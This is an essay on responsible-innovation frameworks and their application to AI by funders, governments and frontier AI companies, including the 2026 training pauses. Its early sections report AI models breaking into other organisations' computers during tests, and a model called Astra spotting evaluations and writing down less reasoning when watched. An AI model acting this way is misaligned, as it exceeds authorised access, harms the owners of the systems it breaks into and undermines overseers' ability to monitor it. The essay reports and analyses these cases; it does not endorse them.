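Frontier AI companies have no equivalent of the EPSRC. When they stopped or postponed work in 2026, they were responding mainly to their own test results and accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main incidents. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that one of its models had broken into other organisations' computers, usually during a test of the model's hacking ability.

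| What the company did | What prompted it | SPICE criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause, February | Concern that less careful rivals would carry on | None |
| OpenAI held back its largest training run, August | The hacking ability of its new model, Astra | Safety |
| Anthropic paused some of its riskier training, August | Concerns about alignment and security | Safety |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | A need for more safety and security work | Safety |
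| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Safety |
| Anthropic postponed its next big training run, November | A decision to raise its alignment and security standards | Safety, and slightly future uses |

Every pause in the table began with a question about safety. Legality was clearly at issue when models broke into other people's systems, but the companies did not give it as their reason for pausing. They announced most of the pauses publicly, which helped with communication, but no company required itself to explain its purpose before restarting, and none waited to find out whether the public wanted the model.

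A stage-gate is little use if the company that controls it can remove it when a rival gets ahead. Anthropic's February change to its Responsible Scaling Policy did the most to weaken the idea of a fixed stage-gate. The company had previously pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it now promises a delay chiefly when it has a clear lead. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

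80,000 Hours, a non-profit that wants more public debate about slowing AI, uses OpenAI's model Astra to show the difficulty. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test the model further, which was expensive. The testers then found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This account is a podcast host's summary and probably leaves out some of OpenAI's reasons. Still, the SPICE panel had treated unfinished work as grounds for withholding permission, while OpenAI could decide for itself that incomplete evidence was good enough.

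Anthropic's delay in November is the clearest case of a company slowing down without an emergency. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, and that before adopting a significant new algorithm, it would assess whether people can still monitor a model. This is responsiveness of a kind, because the company changed a plan in light of what it had learned, but the plan still led to the same model about six weeks later.

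Outsiders also have to take the company's word for the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share offering, filed in October. The newsletter accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It objects that the pause will last until Anthropic is satisfied, by criteria that Anthropic sets.

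### Consent, and the tools to slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

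The statement's condition about science is a demanding version of SPICE's safety criterion, but its condition about the public has no real precedent in the SPICE process. The panel wanted the team to have a way of learning what people thought, though the researchers could have carried on even if people disliked the idea. Under the statement, public reluctance would keep the ban in place even if every scientist were confident. The signatories also worried about people losing their economic role, freedom and dignity, losses that an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities would not find.

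They did not say who would measure public support, whether a majority in one country would be enough, or how to treat a government that refused to join. A ban would also need an authority strong enough to enforce it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such an authority would be the greater danger. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) he warns of "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will come to filter most of the information people receive. His argument has some force against a permanent global licensing body, but many supporters of the ban expect the same centralised control from a company that builds superintelligence alone.

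Employees of the AI companies made a much smaller request in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the launch of their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later reached 1,171 signatures. The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They say that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

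The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, said that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development, which goes beyond what they signed. A person can want a way to slow development without thinking that it is time to use it. The wording probably also helped to attract signatories as senior as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

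The signatories seem to want to develop the ability to respond before settling when to use it. That order is sensible because negotiators would need some way to check that others had slowed down. But the signatories did not say who should decide when to use the tools, or whether anything except danger would be a reason to. Some went further in their own comments. Laura Weidinger, for instance, worried about a race without assurances that the technology will serve the public interest, while John Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

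### Who would hold the gate?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in September and went further than the letter, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that they give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and having third parties confirm that this had happened, not halting training.

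Amodei also explained why he had rejected earlier calls for a pause. He argued that developers could have done little with extra time in 2023, because models were too weak to show the faults that matter now. Developers can learn much more from current models, he said, so a year or two might greatly reduce the danger. People who begin from responsible innovation would use the time differently. Citizens could have used a pause in 2023 to discuss what they wanted from AI, even without a more capable model. Amodei welcomes more time for public deliberation, but his main case for slowing down is technical, and he wants society to have a say in how people use the technology.

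By 30 November, when he published the second part of the essay, Amodei was asking for something closer to a legal stage-gate, with regulators able to block a model's training or release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that testers would look at biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and that an expert agency would set capability thresholds that a developer could not cross without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei gave no figures. It also reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. This would at last give someone outside the company the power to stop a model, but only on safety grounds.

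Anthropic's version of the waiting period is 14 days, which Amodei describes as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost absurdly short. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop rather than slow down a little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for stopping in more detail. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international deal. His group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal was serious, and would resume slowly if the talks failed.

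Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that careful developers can make it safe. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't argue for the claim about safety. Much of the disagreement depends on that claim. If careful work over a year or two can make the risk very small, a short delay is worthwhile and a long one mostly wastes the benefits of AI. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a six-week delay changes very little. Neither side has strong evidence, since nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

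A few hours after Amodei published his proposal, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Engineers in other industries call a documented argument of this kind a safety case. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as the stage-gate did with the SPICE team.

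Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, a question the other proposals don't raise. They warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it went far beyond human understanding. Deciding on a limit goes beyond reducing a known hazard, because people could reasonably want a lower one than the safest developer would accept. Altman called it "a very deep question" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

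They do not explain how society would give its answer. The essay mentions no citizens' panel, vote or regulator. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay also leaves out where the first limit should lie, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from newer techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

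A stage-gate with legal force would need an act of Congress, and such legislation was still only proposed at the beginning of December. TVW reports that President Trump has preferred a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release. However, about four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. These polls measure worry about speed, so legislators have a mandate for delay but very little guidance on which systems people want built.

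After winning the November elections, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually allow a bill to proceed. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

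## What happened when public funders and governments applied the frameworks to AI?

The EPSRC, the British funder that held back the SPICE balloon, also wanted responsible innovation in the rest of the research it funds, which includes much of Britain's academic work on AI. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, also tried to introduce it. All three had money or official standing, which most advocates of the frameworks lack.

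### What the EPSRC asks of researchers

In 2013 the EPSRC turned the four dimensions of responsible innovation into four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA). Suppose a team wants a grant for software that plans the daily rounds of home carers. It would work through them like this:

1. Anticipate. The team describes the impacts its work might have, intended or not. Managers might use the software to shorten visits, for example.
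2. Reflect. The team examines its purposes, motives and assumptions. It might ask why it has treated a shortage of carers as a scheduling problem.
3. Engage. It opens these questions to other people, such as carers and those they visit.
4. Act. It lets the answers change the direction of the research, perhaps by planning for continuity of carer instead of speed.

Purpose therefore has a place in AREA, under "reflect", but EPSRC asks for little proof that anybody has considered it. EPSRC recommends that all researchers show awareness of the principles and commitment to them, and says it does not wish to be prescriptive. It accepts that detailed consideration may be "premature or even unwarranted" in some areas and required in others. Its *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* adds that there is no overarching checklist. This flexibility is sensible for a mathematician whose theorem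 has no foreseeable use, but it also leaves much of the judgement to the applicant, who has the most to lose from an unfavourable answer.

According to the University of Reading's *Ethics and Responsible Research*, assessors score applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the research councils, on ethics and on their approach to responsible research. The score gives applicants a reason to write about these well, but at that stage reviewers can judge only what applicants say they will do.

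When universities explain AREA to their own staff and students, questions about purpose tend to get less attention. University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* calls AREA "all about the 'how'". AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *What is Responsible Research and Innovation and why is it important?*, written for a doctoral training centre, illustrates "anticipate" with a question about health and safety, ethical review, informed consent and data management plans. A careful university would want these anyway, and they would not help a student foresee what a new robot might do to farm work.

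In guidance for the accounts that universities use to put research into practice, EPSRC (2021) observed that many institutions had covered responsible innovation through ethics, transparency or research integrity, and encouraged them to consider its broader side. It wanted responsible innovation to become "business-as-usual" in the long term. ORBIT's *The EPSRC AREA framework, explained for researchers* tries to restore this breadth by having researchers apply each of the framework's verbs to process, product, purpose and people.

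Little is known about how the council's approach has affected research. It had asked researchers to reflect for years without systematically checking whether they did anything differently. Glasgow describes training as mandatory for students in the council's doctoral centres, but *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot study based on surveys and interviews with funded researchers and doctoral students, notes that there had been little empirical work on whether such training changes design practices.

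### Responsible AI UK

UKRI's two largest investments in responsible AI were programmes that differed in approach. Responsible AI UK (RAI UK) focuses on applying AI in particular sectors. Its *Keystone Projects* (2023) offered groups of researchers the programme's largest grants, of £2 million to £3.5 million from a £10 million fund, "to ensure that AI technologies are designed, deployed and used responsibly within societies".

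RAI UK gave applicants little time. It announced the full call on 30 November 2023 and required an expression of interest by 15 December. Invited teams had until 16 February to submit a full proposal, and projects were to start on 1 May. An established partnership could meet these deadlines, but a team that wanted to begin by asking people outside the university which problem to study would have had about two weeks to find them, listen to them and write the expression of interest.

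The University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) reports that £10.5 million was awarded to keystone projects in health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. According to the announcement, the funder made the investments to complement a £1 billion AI portfolio, strengthen public trust in AI and maximise its value.

In those reasons, wider use of AI is the goal and responsibility is a means to it. They do not determine what the researchers find. A team studying AI in policing could conclude that officers should not use a particular tool, and a public funder is more likely than a software vendor to publish that conclusion. But somebody had already chosen AI in policing as the subject, so a researcher who thought the money would do more good in legal aid had no obvious place to apply.

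More recent funding has tied the work closer to national economic policy. In January 2026 RAI UK (2026) announced 11 small projects in areas such as healthcare, education and justice, sharing close to £200,000, or about £18,000 each. It presented them as direct support for the government's mission to harness AI. The programme's *UK RAi Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists having "solidified the UK's position as a world class thought leader" among its achievements. Through a pilot grant, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, UKRI funds work on explaining what AI systems do. It hopes that better explanations could unlock "a further wave of innovation" as well as advance safety and responsible use.

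The phrase "responsible AI" makes the drift easier. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it has no stable definition and doesn't specify who is responsible, for what and to whom. They think the older literature on responsible innovation would improve responsible AI, particularly by showing how to bring affected communities into research.

### BRAID and its seven lessons

BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) has more room for questions about purpose. The Arts and Humanities Research Council is funding it with £15.9 million from 2022 to 2028, and the University of Edinburgh runs it with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC. One fellowship investigates what artists want from AI, and another widens red-teaming to include the question "what other worlds are possible?"

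Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, wrote a history of the field for the programme. They trace the label "responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms used it for research on making products meet social expectations of fairness, privacy and safety. It has since come to mean several things at once: a research agenda, a promise about governance, a kind of product and a community of people. They draw seven lessons:

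- AI is a moving target. A chatbot and a model that predicts the migration of wildlife raise different concerns, and a system's effects often appear only in use. Fixed toolkits therefore need help from monitoring and incident reports after release.
- Affected people are often not users. No company's principles protected artists, designers and writers when generative AI arrived, and early research for BRAID suggests that the tools may be harming British creative workers more than helping them.
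- Narrowly technical methods miss too much. They favour harms that people can count, such as deaths and property damage, over injustice or psychological damage. Technologists also tend to believe that particular developments are inevitable, which discourages everyone else from choosing.
- The field depends on public trust, and publics have to grant AI its legitimacy. Making the tools available to everyone doesn't achieve that.
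- Good intentions are not enough. If a team leader wins promotion only by rushing a product out, her colleagues' scruples will not prevent the harm.
- Ethics and law cover only part of the problem. People also have to deal with the economic, political and cultural forces behind AI.
- There is no final solution. Responsible AI needs continuing care, including more thought about the ultimate goals of AI.

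Several of these lessons restate the 2013 framework with newer examples. The evidence for them is a historical review, which shows patterns but does not test remedies, and a programme funded to promote the arts and humanities would be likely to recommend more of both. The lesson about incentives has the strongest support in Tollon and Vallor's history, where they record that several large companies cut their responsible AI teams once the race over generative AI began.

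Governments retreated too. In February 2025 the UK and the US declined to sign a statement from the Paris AI summit that called, among other things, for AI to be inclusive, ethical and safe. That month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to Tollon and Vallor, removed unfair bias and free speech from its mission. The government was still funding BRAID, which had done good work for years but evidently had little influence on ministers.

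### The Human Brain Project

The largest application of responsible innovation close to AI was the Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience flagship that ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, roughly two-thirds of it from the EU. Its founders hoped to simulate the human brain on a computer, and its researchers also worked on brain-inspired chips and robots. The project had an ethics and society programme with its own staff and budget from the beginning, whereas SPICE's reviewers added conditions after the award.

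The programme's work matched the familiar dimensions fairly closely:

- A foresight laboratory at King's College London, led by the sociologist Nikolas Rose, consulted experts and wrote scenarios about the future of medicine, neuroscience, computing and robotics. It took them back to the project's scientists for discussion.
- Philosophers examined the project's basic ideas, such as what it would mean to simulate a brain and whether a simulation could be conscious.
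- The Danish Board of Technology organised the engagement with citizens and other groups.
- An ethics management team based at De Montfort University in Leicester handled compliance and kept a register on which people could raise concerns. Scientists in each part of the project acted as ethics rapporteurs, carrying questions between the laboratories and the ethicists.

The best example of what this produced is the programme's 2018 opinion on dual use research, which can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. EU rules already limited the project to civilian applications. The programme argued that the line between civilian and military work was too crude, because a police force, an intelligence agency or a government trying to manipulate its citizens could also misuse neuroscience. The opinion therefore covered "political, security, intelligence and military" uses together. Its recommendations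 included training for researchers, and the project set up a working group on dual use.

This increased reflexivity, because scientists who had thought the rule on civilian research settled the matter had to consider who else might use their results. But it gave them little control over those users. The project published much of its work openly and built shared tools, so armies could read its papers without joining the consortium.

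The biggest change in the project's direction came instead from an open letter that a group of neuroscientists sent to the European Commission in July 2014, after the project's leaders had moved to drop cognitive neuroscience from the core programme. The neuroscientists called the project's approach too narrow, criticised its management and threatened a boycott. Several hundred people eventually signed. A mediator's report in 2015 supported many of their complaints, the three-man executive committee lost its power, and the project moved away from promising a simulated brain and towards building research infrastructure. The signatories were asking purpose questions, about what the money was for and who had decided. They succeeded because the project needed their cooperation and the funder needed the project to look credible.

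Bernd Stahl, who directed the project's ethics work, has assessed that work with colleagues in several papers. In *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* (2021), they look back on more than eight years of it and call it one of the largest investments in RRI in a single project. They worried that the work would end with the grant, so they sought to build responsibility into the way EBRAINS, the European research infrastructure the project left behind, operates.

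That is a practical response to a common problem, since most exercises in the literature end when their funding does. But Stahl and his colleagues were judging a programme they had run, and they mainly discuss how RRI can last. It's harder to say which scientific decisions would have been different without the programme. The rapporteurs and the register gave ethicists regular access to the laboratories, but the project never gave them a stage-gate.

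### How European policy moved from RRI to trustworthy AI

The Human Brain Project ran mostly under Horizon 2020, the EU's nearly €80 billion research programme for 2014 to 2020. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defining Responsible Research and Innovation* says the concept began to rise in EU funding in 2010 and became increasingly important through Horizon 2020.

Officials needed a version of RRI that applicants and evaluators could use, so they divided it into five "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access and ethics. They often added governance as a sixth. Each key was worthwhile and already had supporters, and officials could measure some of them, for instance by counting the women on a team or its open-access papers. But anticipation and responsiveness were not among the keys. A team working on facial recognition could recruit equal numbers of men and women,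 publish openly, visit schools, pass an ethics review and hold a public event without discussing whether anyone should be able to identify strangers in the street.

Even this reduced version was adopted unevenly. *Synthesizing an implementation framework for responsible research and innovation* (2019) searched roughly 225 documents for practical criteria, kept 29, and noted that in practice RRI lacked definition and clarity "as well as recognition and uptake". Novitzky and colleagues (2020) reported in *Science*, after a large EU-funded study of Horizon 2020, that the programme had not consistently integrated elements such as ethics, open access and public engagement. The dedicated budget line, Science with and for Society, received about €462 million, roughly 0.6% of the total. The rest of the programme was supposed to absorb RRI as a general concern, but officials and applicants who mainly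 worked on other things had little reason to prioritise it.

*An unfinished journey?* (2021), by Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, describes how the original vision of responsible innovation was reduced to keys over the decade. It also considers what might survive under the Commission's newer interest in open science and under Horizon Europe, the programme that began in 2021. Horizon Europe has no separate programme for science and society. Its legal texts still encourage researchers to design projects with citizens, but they mention RRI only in passing. All three scholars had helped to create responsible innovation and had reason to defend it, so their account of its reduction deserves some weight.

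The Commission had meanwhile chosen a different vocabulary for AI. In 2018 it appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society, who published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" the following year. Trustworthy AI had to be lawful, ethical and robust, and to meet seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, and social and environmental well-being. The guidelines kept some RRI practices, such as consulting people affected by a system. But the requirements describe qualities that a system should have, so people usually apply them after deciding to build one.

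Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, worked on a list of AI uses that Europeans should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He later wrote that other members objected to the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". The final guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead, and Metzinger called the process ethics washing.

The AI Act then replaced voluntary guidance with legal duties that depend on a system's risk tier. It covers fewer questions than RRI but gives officials far more power over them. A developer who ignored the RRI keys would lose, at most, a few marks on a grant application, whereas one who breaches the Act risks heavy fines. The Act also restored part of what Metzinger had lost, because it banned social scoring outright, though it exempted military systems. So the EU did make a few decisions about purpose, but elected politicians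 made them in a contested negotiation, rather than participants in an RRI process.

### The OECD's anticipatory governance

The OECD has used the phrase "anticipatory governance" for more than one thing. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022) follows a 2019 OECD definition, which is embedding strategic foresight throughout government, including policy analysis, engagement and decision-making. Guston wanted anticipatory governance to be a capacity spread across society, but this version places it in ministries. The paper's examples include Canada's foresight office, which has more than 40 staff, and the report on the future that each new Finnish government commissions.

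Foresight of this kind can still unsettle its funders. Prítyi and colleagues emphasise its "challenge function", meaning that foresight teams should include uncomfortable scenarios that expose official assumptions, and need enough independence to do so. Estonia's foresight centre also compares its old scenarios with what happened.

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) is broader. It calls on governments to move from managing technological risks to "getting ahead" of technology, and to consider values when setting research agendas as well as in design. It recommends that citizens help write technology strategies, and so help answer questions of purpose, to bring science funding closer to social priorities. It also warns against letting vocal vested interests dominate. Science|Business reported that science ministers meeting in Paris had committed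 to this approach, which it contrasted with the more laissez-faire attitude of the 1990s and 2000s.

The following year Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, applied the Framework to AI, mostly by showing which existing OECD activities fit its five elements:

| Element | The general Framework | What the OECD offers for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Values shape agendas, research, design and regulation | The OECD AI Principles and a catalogue of tools for applying them |
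| Strategic intelligence | Horizon scanning, foresight and technology assessment | A monitor of AI incidents in the news, and an expert group on AI futures |
| Stakeholder engagement | Citizens and experts design strategies together | Blogs, public consultations and a network of over 400 experts |
| Agile regulation | Trials under supervision, codes of conduct, adaptable rules | Regulatory sandboxes, risk-management standards and checks by companies on their own impacts |
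| International co-operation | Shared norms and evidence | Joint work with the UN and other bodies |

Most of the purpose questions in the general column are missing from the AI column. There, the values that were supposed to guide the agenda become principles for a system already being built, and the citizens who were supposed to help write strategies become readers and respondents. Perset and colleagues say that early engagement should begin with agenda-setting, and that governments should consult citizens only where citizens can influence the decision. But none of their main examples of OECD engagement gives the public that kind of influence.

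The expert group on AI futures shows the strengths and limits of the OECD's foresight. It collected 21 potential benefits of AI, 38 potential risks and 66 possible policies, then picked out the most important. The chosen risks include a few companies or countries gaining too much power, which most company safety frameworks would not cover, and races that leave too little money for safety. The chosen policies include "red line" bans on some uses. The benefits include better healthcare, less poverty and progress on climate change, all achieved through AI. A foresight team exercising its challenge function might have added a future in which governments pursued the same goals mainly by other means, and compared the two.

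Perset and colleagues acknowledge a simpler limitation of the incident monitor. Its software collects incidents from the international press, so it records what journalists notice. Slow changes, such as students losing the habit of writing, rarely become news stories. For risk management itself, Perset and colleagues recommend a four-step process much like the usual cycle, which the Framework was supposed to go beyond.

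They come closest to addressing purpose when they advise companies to set internal policies on "the objectives and limits" of the AI those companies plan to develop. They would extend responsibility to investors, and give the example of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which announced in 2023 that it would ask AI companies in its portfolio to demonstrate accountability and risk management. Unlike most citizens' panels, an investor can ask a company why it is building something and expect an answer, but the fund's published request was about managing risk.

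For AI, the OECD's version mostly means using foresight to improve policy. It is broader than ordinary risk assessment because it covers benefits, slow social effects and international rules. The OECD's general Framework still includes questions about purpose, at the level of national research strategy. Governments could act on that part without waiting for the OECD's AI specialists, and the EU might do so. SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies* suggests that a later OECD primer on strategic intelligence could help EU policymakers take an anticipatory approach in their plans for 2028 to 2034.

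### Do the frameworks avoid politics?

Van Oudheusden (2014), in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, argued that supporters of responsible innovation had neglected politics in two senses. Inside a discussion, people use power to win arguments, for instance by deciding who counts as an expert. Choosing discussion as the method is also political, because it favours people who are good at discussion and assumes that the parties can reason their way to an agreement. A trade union with the power to strike may do better by refusing to take part.

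In a 2015 history of how RRI entered EU policy, De Saille objects to its link to economic growth. The Commission adopted the idea as part of a strategy to create jobs and make Europe more competitive through innovation, so responsible innovation had to be compatible with more innovation. Von Schomberg's early definition, quoted in *Synthesizing an implementation framework for responsible research and innovation*, is about whether the process and "its marketable products" are acceptable, sustainable and desirable. This wording assumes there will be a product to market, so it doesn't cover the case where someone concludes that society would be better off without the product.

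The record on AI supports the criticism about growth. UKRI wanted to maximise the value of AI, RAI UK tied its grants to a government mission, and the OECD's Framework aims to increase the power of governance "both to stimulate innovation and manage risks". Slides by the OECD official Winickoff list inequality, security and the poor fit between technology and social goals among the reasons for governing technology. They also list deficits in public acceptance, which treats a sceptical public as an obstacle. None of these bodies aimed to slow or limit AI development. BRAID came closest to doing so, since Tollon and Vallor argue against the idea that AI's path is inevitable and say that society needs to reflect on its goals.

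The evidence on consensus is more mixed. Metzinger's red lines fit van Oudheusden's account very well, because a group that had to agree on a text softened the parts on which it disagreed. The Human Brain Project also fits, because its ethicists cooperated and changed its procedures, while critics who refused to cooperate changed the project itself. But the ethicists were still willing to criticize, and in their opinion on dual use they told the project's scientists and the EU that an accepted rule was inadequate.

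Defenders can reply that the frameworks' own texts are political enough, since the 2013 questions cover who benefits, who is in control and what the alternatives are, and AREA includes researchers' reflection on their purposes. It is partly fair to blame officials and universities, rather than the scholars, for dropping the politics. But Horizon 2020, the British doctoral centres and the OECD's AI work all dropped much the same questions, which suggests that the frameworks make them too easy to drop. A funder can adopt AREA in full without having to publish its reasons for choosing a programme.

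A better reply is that growth has democratic authority behind it. Elected governments want it, voters often do too, and the EU treaty lists it among its goals. An official who used a research budget to pursue a different economic system would be putting her own opinions in place of democratic decisions. This justifies funders caring about growth, but it does not require every programme on responsible AI to serve it. Governments routinely pay for work that may prove inconvenient, such as audits and public inquiries.

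Responsible innovation doesn't need consensus. The Policy Delphi on European AI was designed to bring out disagreement, and the organisers of the 2008 American forum let six panels write separate reports. Scholars in the field have also answered the point about growth. De Saille and the philosopher Fabien Medvecky (2016) proposed "responsible stagnation", under which slowing or stopping innovation in some areas can be the responsible choice.

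A funder could take up that idea quite cheaply by letting applicants who propose to meet a need without AI compete with those who want to build a system, and by paying a team in full even if it reported halfway through that the system should not exist. RAI UK's keystone call made proposals without AI impossible because it fixed the subject and allowed two weeks for expressions of interest, though nothing in AREA would have prevented a funder from accepting them.

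## What have frontier AI companies done under these names?

Facebook and Google each founded a team called Responsible Innovation in 2018. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, closed its team in September 2022. Google moved its team into a compliance office in 2022 and broke it up in January 2024. OpenAI had no comparable team, but in 2018 it hired Miles Brundage, who was writing a doctorate on responsible innovation and AI under Guston.

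### Meta's team

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president who had spent 25 years designing communication platforms, founded Facebook's team. Stewart (2021), in *Breadth & depth*, compares it to a family doctor who sees the whole patient, tries to catch problems early and refers people to specialists. The team grew to about two dozen engineers, ethicists and experts in fields such as civil rights and anthropology. She describes a typical case roughly like this:

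1. A product team asks for help early in its design work, either in office hours or through a Foresight Workshop.
2. The Responsible Innovation staff help it decide which of ten "dimensions" matter most. They range from privacy, safety and fairness to economic security, the environment and the quality of public debate.
3. They bring in specialists from other departments, employees with relevant experience, outside experts and sometimes members of communities that the product could affect.
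4. Together they look for possible harms and plan how to reduce them. Separate privacy and safety teams review the product before launch.

Most of this resembles the 2013 framework. Staff tried to think ahead while a design could still change, they invited people from outside, and Stewart says they questioned their assumptions about whom a decision would affect. They drew the ten dimensions partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Sustainable Development Goals, much as von Schomberg relied on the EU treaty. But Facebook chose what to take from those documents and could rewrite the list at any time.

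The team was weaker on responsiveness and purpose. Stewart presents it as a source of advice and mentions no power to hold a product back. The discussion also began with a product that somebody already wanted to build, and the staff helped find the most responsible way to build it.

Meta's Responsible Innovation team consulted with more than 100 product teams, according to Information Age's *Meta closes Responsible Innovation team after one year*. (The title is wrong about the team's age, which was about four years.) Early in the pandemic, the team wrote guidance asking people who designed COVID-19 features to consider whether profiteers could exploit a tool or whether it might spread misinformation.

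The Responsible Innovation team's best-known change was to Facebook's dating app. Sinclair's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Zvika Krieger, who had led the team, said it was involved in the decision not to let users filter matches by race. A race filter would have worked as designed and some users would have wanted it, so an engineer looking for faults would have had nothing to report. Somebody had to argue that Facebook shouldn't help people sort one another by race. Still, this is one example from the team's former head, and "involved" leaves open whether the app's designers would have made the same decision without the team.

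The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had closed its Responsible Innovation team. In the extract in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*, Meta spokesman Eric Porterfield says the company remained committed to the team's goals but thought the money would be better spent on issue-specific teams. Most members would continue similar work elsewhere in Meta, though the company did not guarantee them jobs. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) presents the decision as part of wider cost cuts.

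Stewart had in effect answered Porterfield's argument fifteen months earlier. Facebook already had specialist teams for subjects such as privacy and safety when she wrote. She had founded Responsible Innovation because these subjects overlap and conflict, and she wanted someone to consider them together before the design was settled. Meta could reasonably decide that specialists would do more good, but it gave up the early, general review the team was created to provide.

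Meta released Llama, its first widely used language model, in February 2023, five months after the closure. The team's record therefore shows how Meta applied the idea to social media and virtual reality, but not how the idea would have worked on a frontier model.

### How Google reviewed its projects

Google's team, founded by Jen Gennai, had a more formal task of applying the company's AI Principles. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google published the principles in 2018 after protests over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract that it did not renew. The drafting seems to have started before the protests, because Google's staff biography *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* says she wrote the principles with a group of experts in 2017.

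Google's 2022 *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes its review process. A team could ask experts for advice when it began building a model or feature, and could request a formal review before launch. Reviewers rated the risk by considering the effects on people and society if the product failed or did not exist. They could then approve the project, with or without conditions, or reject it. If a new application might affect several product areas, a council of senior executives made the final decision.

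The power to refuse gave these reviewers more formal authority than Stewart describes at Facebook, but how much they used it is less clear. Google reported that it had doubled its fairness consultations and that 68% more reviews had led to documentation for a model or dataset, but it gave no number for refusals. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* adds that most teams did not have to seek a review, though Gennai encouraged them to do so early.

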